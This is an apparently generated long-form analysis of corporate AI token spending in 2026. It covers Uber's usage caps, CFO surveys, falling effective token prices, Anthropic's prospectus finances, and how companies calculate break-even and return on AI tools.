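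A cap also restricts the heaviest users, who may be getting the most done. InternetUA reports that in data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, the heaviest users were twice as productive as others and used ten times the resources. Suppose an ordinary developer uses $200 of tokens a month and a heavy user $2,000. If the tokens cause the difference in productivity, the extra $1,800 buys as much output as a second ordinary developer, for a small fraction of the salary. But heavy users may have been better developers to begin with, and another vendor, Faros AI, found that errors in the code rose along with productivity. A company that doesn't check for this may not know whether its cap is cutting productive work or waste. Letting employees apply for exceptions, as Uber does, reduces the risk of blocking productive work but adds some paperwork.

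Changing the default model can save money without anyone running out of tokens. Wang complained that employees at many companies use Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, even emails. Uber also lowered the default amount of reasoning. It found that medium effort gave the best ratio of cost to output with advanced models, according to Orosz's Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, *The Pulse*.

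But a model with a lower price per token may need more tokens for the same request, as SoftwareSeni's *How You Can Be Like Uber and Slash Your AI Costs* points out, so companies need to compare the cost of finished tasks. Uber has done this for code reviews. The most expensive open-weight model it tested costs $0.30 per review, while the frontier models cost between $0.50 and $2.50.

The largest saving there is $2.20 a review. Willison cites a median pay package of $330,000 for Uber's American software engineers, which is about $165 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, $2.20 pays for 48 seconds of an engineer's time. If the cheaper review misses a problem that takes someone an extra minute to find, the company loses money. By the same comparison, cheap models are the better choice for work that nobody has to check closely or that a company does in huge volumes.

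Automatic routing software classifies each request by difficulty and sends the easy ones to cheaper models, so employees don't have to choose. Uber does this with smaller tasks. The router can misclassify a hard task as easy, and the employee may not know which model produced the poor answer. Switching models in the middle of a session also adds cost, because each model keeps its own cache and the new one has to process the whole session history at full price before it can read it at a discount.

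Companies can also reduce how much text an agent rereads. Uber limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even on models that can take a million. Beyond that point, its software compacts the record, replacing it with a shorter summary. At the Opus 5.5 rate for cached text, a step that rereads a million tokens costs 20 cents, and one that rereads 400,000 costs 8 cents. After the cache has expired, the same steps cost $5.00 and $2.00. The summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later, so engineers have to plan their work around that risk.

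Uber also made its cache last an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than five minutes. Anthropic charges more for storing text for an hour, so this setting saves money only when people pause and come back.

Charging AI costs to the departments that incur them gives each manager a reason to ask whether a use is worth the money. Stanciuc reports that Atlassian has put its engineers on AI budgets. Uber shows engineers the running cost of a session as they work. It also tracks cost by tool, user and session, according to Waydev, which sells similar tracking. It is unclear how much any of this saves by itself. Before a company can charge departments, it has to trace tokens to teams, which is why Storment's trillions of rows matter. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, has announced a Tokenomics Foundation to write common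 standards for this kind of accounting.

Charging departments for AI can also discourage good uses. An engineering team, for example, may have little reason to pay for an agent that saves hours of work only for the support team.

Dropping a leaderboard costs nothing and removes employees' reason to pad their token counts. But it also takes away an easy way to push reluctant employees to try the tools, and some may read the change as a signal to use AI less. Uber's AI use kept growing after its spending levelled off, so rankings probably weren't the main reason for demand there.

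### How many companies overran

Deloitte's quarterly CFO Signals survey gives a broader view of the problem than stories about famous companies. For the second-quarter round, Deloitte surveyed 200 chief financial officers at North American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue from May 22 to June 7 (*CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk*, 2026). Their top internal concern about AI was uncertain or opaque costs, which 46% named, ahead of a lack of confidence in using AI in key operations (35%). Respondents could evidently choose more than one of what Deloitte calls their "biggest" concerns, since the published shares add up to more than 100%. With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

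The same survey suggests some reasons why costs are opaque. In it, 43% of respondents said poor visibility into AI tools or their use was an obstacle to company-wide oversight, and 51% said the same of a lack of authority. Deloitte's announcement says that 96% of finance chiefs were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance, but that includes the 53.5% who were only somewhat confident.

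Most companies in Deloitte's third-quarter survey would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if its cost went over the approved limit (Deloitte, *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, 2026; O'Bannon, *CFOs Cite AI Cost-Governance Gaps in Survey*, October 23, 2026). At Wang's example company, which spends $4 million a month, a delay of five business days would cost almost another $1 million. Vendors such as Anthropic let an administrator set a limit that stops work automatically, so the delay probably has more to do with who can order a pause and what work it would interrupt than with the technology.

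U.S. Bank's *Finance leaders acting on opportunities, not waiting for perfect conditions* (2026) gives the best estimate of how many companies went over budget. The bank surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders at American companies with revenue of at least $100 million between August 5 and 27. At 51% of the companies, spending on AI tools and platforms had exceeded the budget in the previous 12 months.

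That figure leaves out companies that don't track their AI usage costs, and it combines slight overruns with serious ones. It supports the claim that overruns are common among larger firms that track these costs, but not that half of American companies had an overrun like Uber's. The Ramp data suggest that very few spent enough to have one.

The bank's spring survey found that finance chiefs tracked the return on an average of 41% of their AI investments. Of those, 47% had a positive return, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Together, these figures imply that companies had measured a gain on about 19% of their AI investments. Most of the rest had not been measured, and the others had broken even or lost money.

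Overruns have not led most companies to plan smaller budgets. In July, 85% of financial services and insurance firms planned to raise their AI budgets over the next year (PYMNTS, *85% of Financial Firms Plan AI Budget Increases*, 2026). In November, Capital One published a survey of 1,000 financial decision-makers at companies with revenue between $20 million and $2 billion. It found that these companies were directing more money to AI, cybersecurity, IT and staff training, while planned spending on marketing and sales had fallen (Bacudo, *US middle market firms boost AI investment, survey finds*, 2026).

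A company can raise its AI budget while tightening control over spending. If it used up its 2026 allowance by April, it needs a larger one for 2027 to keep spending at the same rate, even if it caps each employee's use. Plans to spend more are therefore weak evidence that companies are happy with what they got, but better evidence that the overruns haven't turned them off AI.

In Deloitte's separate Finance Trends 2027 survey, conducted in 26 countries in the spring, 35% of senior finance executives planned to keep their current practices for managing AI costs because they thought the costs and complexity would "remain modest", ESG Dive reports. That view is reasonable for a company that pays Ramp's median of about $16 per employee a month.

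Responsibility for AI bills may be shifting to finance. According to Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte*, Deloitte's September results suggest that blown budgets are drawing finance chiefs into AI oversight, which chief executives had often led. In the second-quarter survey, 19% of finance chiefs said they had the greatest responsibility for AI governance, while 12% named the chief executive. The most common answer, at 33%, was the chief information security officer, whose main job is to prevent breaches and leaks.

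### Complaints from the top, and the case for caps as housekeeping

Some of the sharpest criticism came from executives who sell AI software. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told CNBC in July that something had gone "completely wrong". He said American businesses were privately "livid" about paying so much for tokens that create no value, while the model makers got hold of their intellectual property. Palantir sells software with built-in AI models that companies and governments use to analyse their own data, so it stands to gain if customers decide that buying tokens directly from the model makers is a bad deal. Karp also didn't name the companies he was speaking for, so their views can't be checked.

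Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that companies pay twice for AI, once in tokens and again by handing over their proprietary data. He conceded that tokenmaxxing can be addictive. Microsoft sells its own AI assistants, as well as cloud services on which companies can run models from many vendors, and the post promoted that approach. The Associated Press thought it unusual for Nadella to question the leading AI providers' assurances about data protection.

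Both men combine two objections that call for different remedies. A company that objects to cost can cap its spending or choose a cheaper model. One that fears losing its data needs different contract terms or a model it runs on its own computers. Karp's claim that the tokens create no value also fits badly with what the companies in these cases did, because most of them set limits or moved the work to other tools when they would have cancelled if they had believed him. Their behaviour doesn't prove the tokens create value either, because companies that measure the return on less than half of their AI investments could be wrong about the rest.

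Moody's Ratings, which assesses how likely companies are to repay their debts, has less at stake in which AI product customers choose. In July it published a report recommending a more disciplined approach. Vincent Gusdorf, its head of AI analytics, said that AI makes it very easy to create something you don't need, and that people realised the tools were expensive once the bills piled up. He advised using them wisely, a milder conclusion than Karp's.

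Willison (2026) sees Uber's cap in roughly the same way. He argues that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become, so an overrun was not very surprising. He considers the $1,500 limit rational and much more sensible than leaderboards that encourage people to compete on token use. An engineer who used two tools up to the limit would cost $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package. Under Huang's rule of thumb, the figure would be 50%.

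Uber can also afford these sums. It spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, according to Angelo, or about $3.8 billion a year at that rate. If 5,000 engineers each spent the full $36,000, the total would be $180 million, just under 5% of that annual figure. An expense of that size deserves a limit and someone to monitor it, as travel and cloud computing do. Uber's spokesperson similarly told Bloomberg that the caps were a straightforward way to encourage staff to adopt agents responsibly. By that standard, it was unusual that so many companies in early 2026 had given employees an expensive metered service without a limit.

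## Why spending slowed while use kept growing

Uber was not the only company whose AI use rose while its bill stayed flat. In August and September 2026, Ramp's customers as a group used more tokens each month but spent about the same on them. Kharazian had not seen this in Ramp's data before, as Phillips reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026). The arithmetic behind it is simple:

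spending = effective price × tokens

If token use grows by 25% and the effective price falls by 20%, spending doesn't change, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.

The effective price that Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March and had fallen 41%, to $0.68, by early September, according to Ramp. By October 22, Ramp's data showed a peak of $1.22 in late February and a price 48% below it, or about $0.63. Ramp has evidently revised the series, so figures from different months aren't exactly comparable. On November 11, Kharazian reported that the price had fallen another 21% over the previous month, which would bring it to about $0.50 if it started from $0.63.

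Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, between August 1 and early September, while Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. The table shows end-of-July prices calculated from those figures.

| 2026 | Effective price per million tokens | Spending | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | about $0.77 at OpenAI and $1.15 at Anthropic by the end of the month | rising | rising |
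| August and September | $0.48 and $0.90 by early September | flat | rising |
| October | 21% lower than a month earlier | up 1.65% | up about 29%, by calculation |

### What the October figures imply

Spending rose 1.65% from September to October. If the price per token fell 21%, token use must have grown about 29% (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.287).

Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. With logarithms, which treat rises and falls evenly, the October figures give

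ln(1.287) / ln(0.79) = 0.252 / −0.236 ≈ −1.07

A price cut leaves total spending unchanged at an elasticity of exactly −1, raises it at −1.5 and lowers it at −0.5.

This result mostly restates the fact that spending was flat. In any month when spending barely changes, token use has to grow by about enough to offset the fall in price, so the elasticity comes out near −1 however far the price fell.

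The periods also differ, since the 1.65% rise in spending compares two calendar months, while the 21% fall in price probably runs from about October 11 to November 11. If the average price in October was only 10% below September's, token use rose by about 13%. The spending figure also covers all AI payments, including seats, while the price covers only tokens from two vendors. This difference hardly matters, because token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, which with the 21% fall in price implies that token use rose by 27% to 29%.

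The figures also can't show that lower prices caused the extra use, because the effective price depends partly on what buyers choose to do. Suppose a company sends Claude Opus 5.5 10 million input tokens a month at $4 per million, which costs $40. It then gives its agents longer tasks, and they reread another 90 million tokens a month from the cache at $0.20 per million, which costs $18. Its token use grows tenfold, its bill rises by 45%, and its effective price drops from $4.00 to $0.58 per million. The formula would give an elasticity of −1.19, although Anthropic didn't change any price.

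Spending caps can have a similar effect. An employee who always uses up a $1,500 monthly allowance spends $1,500 at any price, so the elasticity is exactly −1. That figure doesn't show how much AI the employee would use without a cap. Some of October's growth also came from new buyers, since the share of Ramp customers paying for AI rose by a percentage point.

### Do cheaper tokens raise spending?

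In the spring, many industry observers expected falling prices to increase total spending. They cited the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw the same thing happening with AI. The article's evidence was an index from the data firm Silicon Data showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

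Phillips describes that index as a volume-weighted average of token prices that reflects which models people use. When it doubled, buyers were paying more per token, probably because they were choosing more expensive models. The doubling therefore can't show that cheaper tokens raise spending. The index has since fallen 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October.

Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) provides better evidence, having found that average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. Prices of comparable models fell over that period, but agents also became much more useful, and Ramp's effective price peaked that spring. The growth is therefore consistent with the Jevons paradox but does not prove it. Since August, use has grown only fast enough to keep spending roughly level.

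### What made tokens cheaper

Spending fell partly because vendors cut their prices. OpenAI has reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% since launch. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that Luna now cost less than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. Anthropic announced price cuts in August. Its filings show that Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to SaaStr. SaaStr considers this a main reason heavy users' spending stalled in August and September. But Anthropic didn't publish its safety report on Opus 5.5 until September, so the model can't explain the August stall, though it could account for a good part of the fall in October.

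Companies also moved work to standard models. Frontier models' share of the tokens Ramp tracks fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. That was still higher than at the start of July, so part of the drop reversed a recent spike. Kharazian has heard from businesses that set cheaper models as the default for all staff, and says they increasingly use OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

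A shift of that size can't explain most of the price fall. Suppose a frontier token costs five times as much as a standard one. With a 53% frontier share, the average token costs 3.12 times the standard price (0.53 × 5 + 0.47). With a 45% share, it costs 2.80 times the standard price, which is 10% less. Even if standard tokens were free, the average would fall by only 15%, but each vendor's effective price had fallen by at least 22% since August 1.

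Moving off a frontier model doesn't always lower the average price per token, either. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens in Ramp's data but only 23% of the spending on them, so its users paid slightly less per token than OpenAI's average. This may be because coding agents were rereading a lot of cached text. Anthropic's Fable 5 was more expensive to use, as its list price would suggest. It made up 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11.4% of the spending on them, which works out to about twice the average price of Anthropic's other tokens. Kharazian took its low uptake a month after launch as a sign that businesses had reached a limit on what they would pay for better performance.

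By October, frontier models' share of spending was rising again, from 67.7% to 69.5%, so a move to standard models probably didn't cause most of that month's 21% fall in price.

Buyers also changed providers. OpenAI's tokens cost about half as much as Anthropic's, and OpenAI's share of the total was growing. At early September prices, moving a tenth of all tokens from Anthropic to OpenAI would lower the average price by about 4 cents, or 6%. Kharazian told Axios that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model comes out.

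Longer agent tasks also lower the average price, because most of the text that agents reread comes from the cache at a steep discount. Chris Clark, co-founder of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, named this as one cause of falling prices but didn't say how large the effect is. The Opus example shows that it could be substantial. Rereading also raises the token count, so some of the gap between use and spending may come from agents rereading their own records, without a matching increase in finished work.

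### How much work has moved to open-weight models

Open-weight models have probably had less effect on Ramp's price series than on the wider market, because the series covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. When a company moves work to an open-weight model, it spends less with those two, but the tokens it moves drop out of the average. Open-weight models would affect the price indirectly, by leading vendors to cut prices to keep customers, as OpenAI may have done with Luna.

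In Ramp's September report, 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used open-weight models, up from 6.1% a month earlier. Those businesses made up 3.6% of all Ramp customers. The true share is probably lower, because Ramp counts companies as users if they pay a platform for access to many models, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But Ramp's count misses companies that download a model and run it on their own computers. It also measures companies rather than tokens, so if a few heavy users move a large share of their work, the number of adopters barely changes but the vendors lose a lot of revenue.

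Developers who use OpenRouter already rely mostly on cheap models. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, found that six models accounted for 80% of the volume among the platform's leading models in the week of August 10. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with his figure of $20 for Fable 5, and scored about 77% as high as the best models did on a general benchmark. But people come to OpenRouter to choose between models, so they are more likely than most companies to pick a cheap one.

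Newer competitors will probably affect future prices more than they have contributed to the decline so far. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), Kharazian argued that cheaper models, including some built for specific business tasks, were pushing spending down. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sold to 6.3% of Ramp's customers in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian expects it to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, but it was too small over the summer to explain much of a decline that began in March.

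### Summer holidays

Ramp also suggested that spending dipped in August because many engineers take holidays then. It has seen similar dips in November and December. Stevens found that business use of AI closely follows the working week, so use should fall in a month when more people are away. Spending by Ramp's heaviest users fits this explanation, since it fell in August and mostly recovered in September.

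Holidays don't explain the slowdown in spending. They reduce token use, but token use grew in August, and they don't explain a lower price per token. In October, with staff back at work, total spending rose only 1.65%.

SaaStr estimated that summer holidays could explain Anthropic's slowdown only if they reduced use about two and a half times as much as the December holidays did. Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.84 billion in the second quarter and $5.40 billion in the third. Matching the second-quarter increase would have taken another $1.44 billion, about 8% of what third-quarter revenue would then have been. The December holidays cut use by about 20% for two weeks, or about 3% of a quarter's use.

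That rules out holidays as the whole explanation, but they could still be a large part of it. A summer dip the size of the December one would have cost Anthropic about $570 million. Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new models and contract discounts cost it about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Together, the two would account for about four fifths of the shortfall. SaaStr concluded that price cuts mattered more than summer, but they could have mattered about equally if the summer dip was that large. No published data show whether it was.

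Competition may also have slowed spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to strong new models from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Friar said OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers paying by usage. An amended filing a week later reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

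Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher without the $600 million in price cuts and discounts. That is small compared with the 22% fall in its effective price among Ramp's customers between August 1 and early September. The two figures cover different customers and periods, and the $600 million includes only contract discounts and price cuts on new models. It excludes the lower effective price customers pay when they switch from Opus to Sonnet or their agents reread more cached text. The gap suggests that changes in what customers bought lowered Anthropic's effective price more than its own cuts did.

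Anthropic has many large customers, but few have promised to stay. Nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future revenue, less than three months of sales at the second-quarter rate. Customers also expect new products. More than 80% of revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026), so a customer's past loyalty is a poor guide to where it will buy next year.

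Anthropic's own obligations run much longer. The October filing listed at least $475 billion in future purchases of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, and Anthropic owes much of this no matter how little its customers use. The amended filing put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But either side can cancel one of these commitments, a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

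Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering lower token rates to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

### Are today's prices subsidised?

Some analysts argue that AI vendors use investors' money to sell below cost, and will have to raise prices once investors want profits. In June, after Anthropic had announced its plan to go public, the research firm Forrester advised companies in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* to identify where usage-based cost increases could hurt them. Forrester expected pressure from public investors to change how Anthropic behaves.

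The argument was correct about flat-fee plans, whose heaviest users have paid more since vendors began charging them by usage. GitHub switched as part of an effort to build a "sustainable" business, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

It is weaker for metered tokens. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers' tokens, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Its prices were far above this computing cost, though it also had other costs of selling.

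The argument is stronger when it includes the cost of developing new models. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research in the same six months. It can't stop that spending without losing customers, because most of its revenue comes from recent models. Anthropic earned about $1.35 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for customers and research combined. It claims more than $2 of revenue per dollar of computing infrastructure, so it is presumably using a narrower or more recent measure.

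Even with research included, Anthropic has come close to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. The company blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. It bought about $5 billion of short-term computing that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

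OpenAI's finances fit the subsidy argument much better. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press accounts of OpenAI's audited statements. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, cites figures from The Information that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and lost about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. Investors are clearly covering part of OpenAI's costs. But those totals don't separate the cost of serving tokens from the cost of research, so they can't show whether OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to produce.

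A vendor that is losing money overall still can't raise prices if customers will go elsewhere. OpenAI, the vendor with the larger losses, has cut its prices faster. Long-term computing commitments may also keep prices down. Once a company has paid for computing capacity it can't return, serving another token costs it little, so selling that capacity cheaply is better than leaving it idle.

Prices could still rise if demand outgrows the available computing, if a vendor gets far enough ahead of its rivals, or if weaker competitors run out of money. Demand was arguably outgrowing computing in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity, yet its effective price fell. Anthropic also doesn't need to raise prices soon to stay in business. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On November 18, it priced its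 shares at $83, which would bring in about $79 billion before fees from the shares the company itself was selling (Anthropic, 2026).

Forrester also advised companies to resist long-term contracts. This makes more sense if prices keep falling, because a company that has promised a fixed minimum spend then has to find more work for the AI each year to use up what it has paid for. A buyer who was sure prices would rise would want to lock in today's rates.

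## How a company works out whether AI pays

To work out its return on AI, a company has to estimate both the full cost and the value, and most of the numbers are uncertain. Falling token prices reduce only one part of the cost, and even a cheap tool wastes money if it adds nothing.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calculates the return on AI for an imaginary company with 500 technical staff. The report comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that studies how software teams perform. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in a favourable answer, but the report gives its assumptions and readers can change them.

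### The full cost

| First-year cost in DORA's example | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and usage | $330 per person | $165,000 |
| Infrastructure | flat sum | $100,000 |
| Training | $9,600 per person | $4,800,000 |
| Output lost while staff learn | 15% of staff costs for three months | $3,300,000 |
| Total | | $8,365,000 |

The vendor bill is only 2% of this total, which is far too low for a company that uses coding agents heavily. If each developer used $1,500 of tokens a month, which is Uber's limit for one tool, the bill would be $9 million a year and the total would be $17.2 million.

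DORA also describes costs that it doesn't price directly. Someone has to connect the tools to the company's systems, maintain the tools and check what they produce. If an engineer costs $16,000 a month and spends three hours of a 40-hour week checking AI-written code, the checking costs $1,200 a month, nearly as much as a $1,500 token bill. A company that has already subtracted checking time from its time savings shouldn't count this cost again. Deloitte points out that security also costs more, because AI tools add systems and data flows that attackers can exploit.

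Some errors get through the checks. DORA's imaginary company releases 50 software updates a year, and 5% of them fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix and costs $100,000 an hour. With AI, the company releases 56 updates a year and 6% fail, which adds $344,000 a year to the cost of failures.

### The possible gains

AI can lower a company's costs, increase its output, raise its revenue or improve the quality of its work. Saving time doesn't lower costs by itself, since the company still pays the same salaries. DORA assumes that developers spend the saved time on other useful work, so the company avoids hiring more people. In the example, the company saves $11 million on staff costs of $88 million, which implies that developers save 12.5% of their time. Six extra product features bring in almost $1 million. After subtracting the cost of the extra failures, the value is about $11.6 million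 and the return is 39%.

DORA warns against counting the same saved hour twice but seems to do so in its own example. It counts the time developers save as avoided hiring, then adds revenue from the six features, which they may have built in that same time. Without the feature revenue, the return falls to 27%.

Better quality is harder to price. DORA says that replacing a developer costs 1.5 to 2 times their annual salary, so a tool that helps a company keep its developers could be worth a lot. DORA leaves this out of its total because the link between the tool and retention varies too much.

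The 39% return depends heavily on the assumptions. In DORA's cautious scenario, value is 20% lower and costs are 50% higher, which turns the return into a 26% loss. Its optimistic scenario gives a 109% gain. If the other assumptions stay the same, the return turns negative once the vendor bill passes about $570 per developer a month. DORA rightly presents the calculation as a rough estimate to start a discussion. A company can tell whether the forecast was right only by comparing it with the results, and Deloitte notes that some companies keep funding approved projects without checking whether they met expectations.

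### The break-even gain

A company can also ask how much AI would have to help a worker to cover its cost. Let w be the worker's monthly cost and c the company's monthly spending on AI for that worker. Let g be the rise in output if the worker spent all the time AI saves on more work of the same kind. Usually only a share r of that time becomes useful output, for reasons such as delays elsewhere in the company.

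If the worker's normal output is worth w, the extra output is worth r·g·w. AI breaks even when this equals its cost:

r·g·w = c, so g = c / (r·w)

The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* puts an American software engineer's pay at roughly $16,000 a month. At that pay, a $1,500 monthly AI bill has a break-even gain of 1,500 / 16,000, or 9.4%, if r = 1. The table also includes Ramp's October figures for the median paying company and the top 1%, and shows how much time AI would have to save in a 40-hour week.

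| AI cost per month | Break-even gain, r = 1 | Time saved per week | Break-even gain, r = 0.5 | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 0.1% | 2 minutes | 0.2% | 5 minutes |
| $1,500 | 9.4% | 3.4 hours | 18.8% | 6.3 hours |
| $10,200 | 64% | 15.6 hours | 128% | 22.4 hours |

At the median company's level of spending, almost any real benefit covers the bill. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reached a similar result for Microsoft's office assistant. It calculated that a mid-level employee would cover the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks. The evaluation didn't measure how much time Copilot saved on basic tasks, so it doesn't show whether the licences covered their cost.

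The break-even gain also depends on who uses the tool. Covering the same $1,500 would take a gain of 30% from someone who costs $5,000 a month, but only 5.5% from an Uber engineer on the median package of $330,000 a year. The $16,000 figure includes only pay, so adding benefits and other employment costs would lower the break-even gain a little.

A company that counts only the vendor bill in c will underestimate the gain it needs to break even. Other first-year costs come to about $1,370 per developer a month on DORA's figures, mostly for training and lost output. Adding them to a $1,500 bill raises the break-even gain from 9.4% to about 18%, or 36% if half the saved time is lost. Much of the extra cost should disappear after the first year.

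The formula treats extra output as worth what the worker costs. The output could be worth more, since companies usually hire people expecting to earn more from their work than they pay them. It could also be worth less, because a company tends to do its most valuable work first and AI may only help it get to less valuable tasks. The formula also leaves out changes in quality, as well as work that nobody could have done without AI.

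### Average and marginal return

A company can gain from AI overall and still be right to cap it. The average return compares the whole gain with the whole cost, while the marginal return compares only the extra gain with the extra cost. These made-up figures are for one engineer in one month:

| AI spending | Value of extra output | Gain after AI cost | Average return | Return on the latest increase |
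|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1,600 | $1,400 | 700% | 700% |
| $500 | $2,400 | $1,900 | 380% | 167% |
| $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,500 | 100% | −40% |
| $3,000 | $3,300 | $300 | 10% | −80% |

At $3,000 a month the company is still $300 ahead and can truthfully report a positive return. But the last $1,500 produced only $300 of extra output. A cap of $500 would leave the company $1,900 ahead.

A company that aimed for the highest percentage would stop at $200 and lose $500 of possible gain. The consulting firm BCG advises companies to optimise the ratio of economic return to the combined cost of people and tokens, which has the same problem. Suppose a worker costs $16,000 and produces $20,000 of value, a ratio of 1.25. If spending $1,500 on tokens adds $1,700 of value, the company is $200 better off, but the ratio falls to 1.24.

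BCG also argues that token caps hold back high-return work, a risk that Uber reduces by allowing exceptions. If another engineer's last $1,500 of tokens produced $5,000 of value, a $500 cap on everyone would cost the company more than it saved on the first engineer. This is a reason to vary the limits by type of work rather than remove them.

Money a company has already spent shouldn't affect how much it decides to spend on tokens. Suppose it has also paid $2,500 per engineer for training. Counting that, it loses $600 per engineer if it spends $500 on tokens, but $1,100 if it cuts tokens to $200.

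Jellyfish's *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective* (2026) reports figures for 12,000 developers in the first quarter of 2026. The fifth who used the fewest tokens spent about $3 each on them and had an average of 11 code changes merged, meaning accepted into the main version of the software. The top fifth spent $1,822 each and merged 23. The 12 extra changes came with about $1,819 of extra spending, or $152 per change. Jellyfish concludes that heavy use isn't cost effective at the extremes. But an engineer who costs $48,000 a quarter and merges 11 changes costs about $4,400 per change, so $152 would be cheap if the tokens produced the extra work.

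The stronger case for a cap is that extra tokens may produce no extra changes. In a later review, Jellyfish compared use of Cursor at 324 companies. The first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 merged changes per million tokens, and each later increase with well under one per million. Companies in the fourth fifth by token use merged slightly fewer changes than those in the third. Some heavy users may have been building prototypes, which a count of merged changes leaves out. But if the tokens produced neither more changes nor useful prototypes, they were wasted, however much a change is worth.

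### Misleading measures

Token counts show how much AI a company uses but not what it gets in return. Jellyfish found that 96% of the tokens in its data were stored text that agents reread, and only 0.4% were code that the model wrote. People at Meta padded token counts partly by having agents do research for hours, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips.

Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, calls this an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Token counts can still help a company notice a runaway agent. Conaway reports that Shopify replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added automatic limits for that purpose.

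Lines of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated what this meant for research output with a standard economic model:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

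AI may also write longer code for the same result. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in lines to 4.4 times, which the same formula converts to about 2.1 times the output. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa still thinks a gain of about 2.5 times, well below the eightfold rise in lines, is reasonable for Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

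Employees' estimates of time saved are unreliable because people misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI, and because they use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier METR trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. If AI helps someone build a chart in one hour that would have taken five by hand, the employee would report four hours saved. But if nobody would have built the chart without AI, the company has spent an extra hour on a chart of doubtful value.

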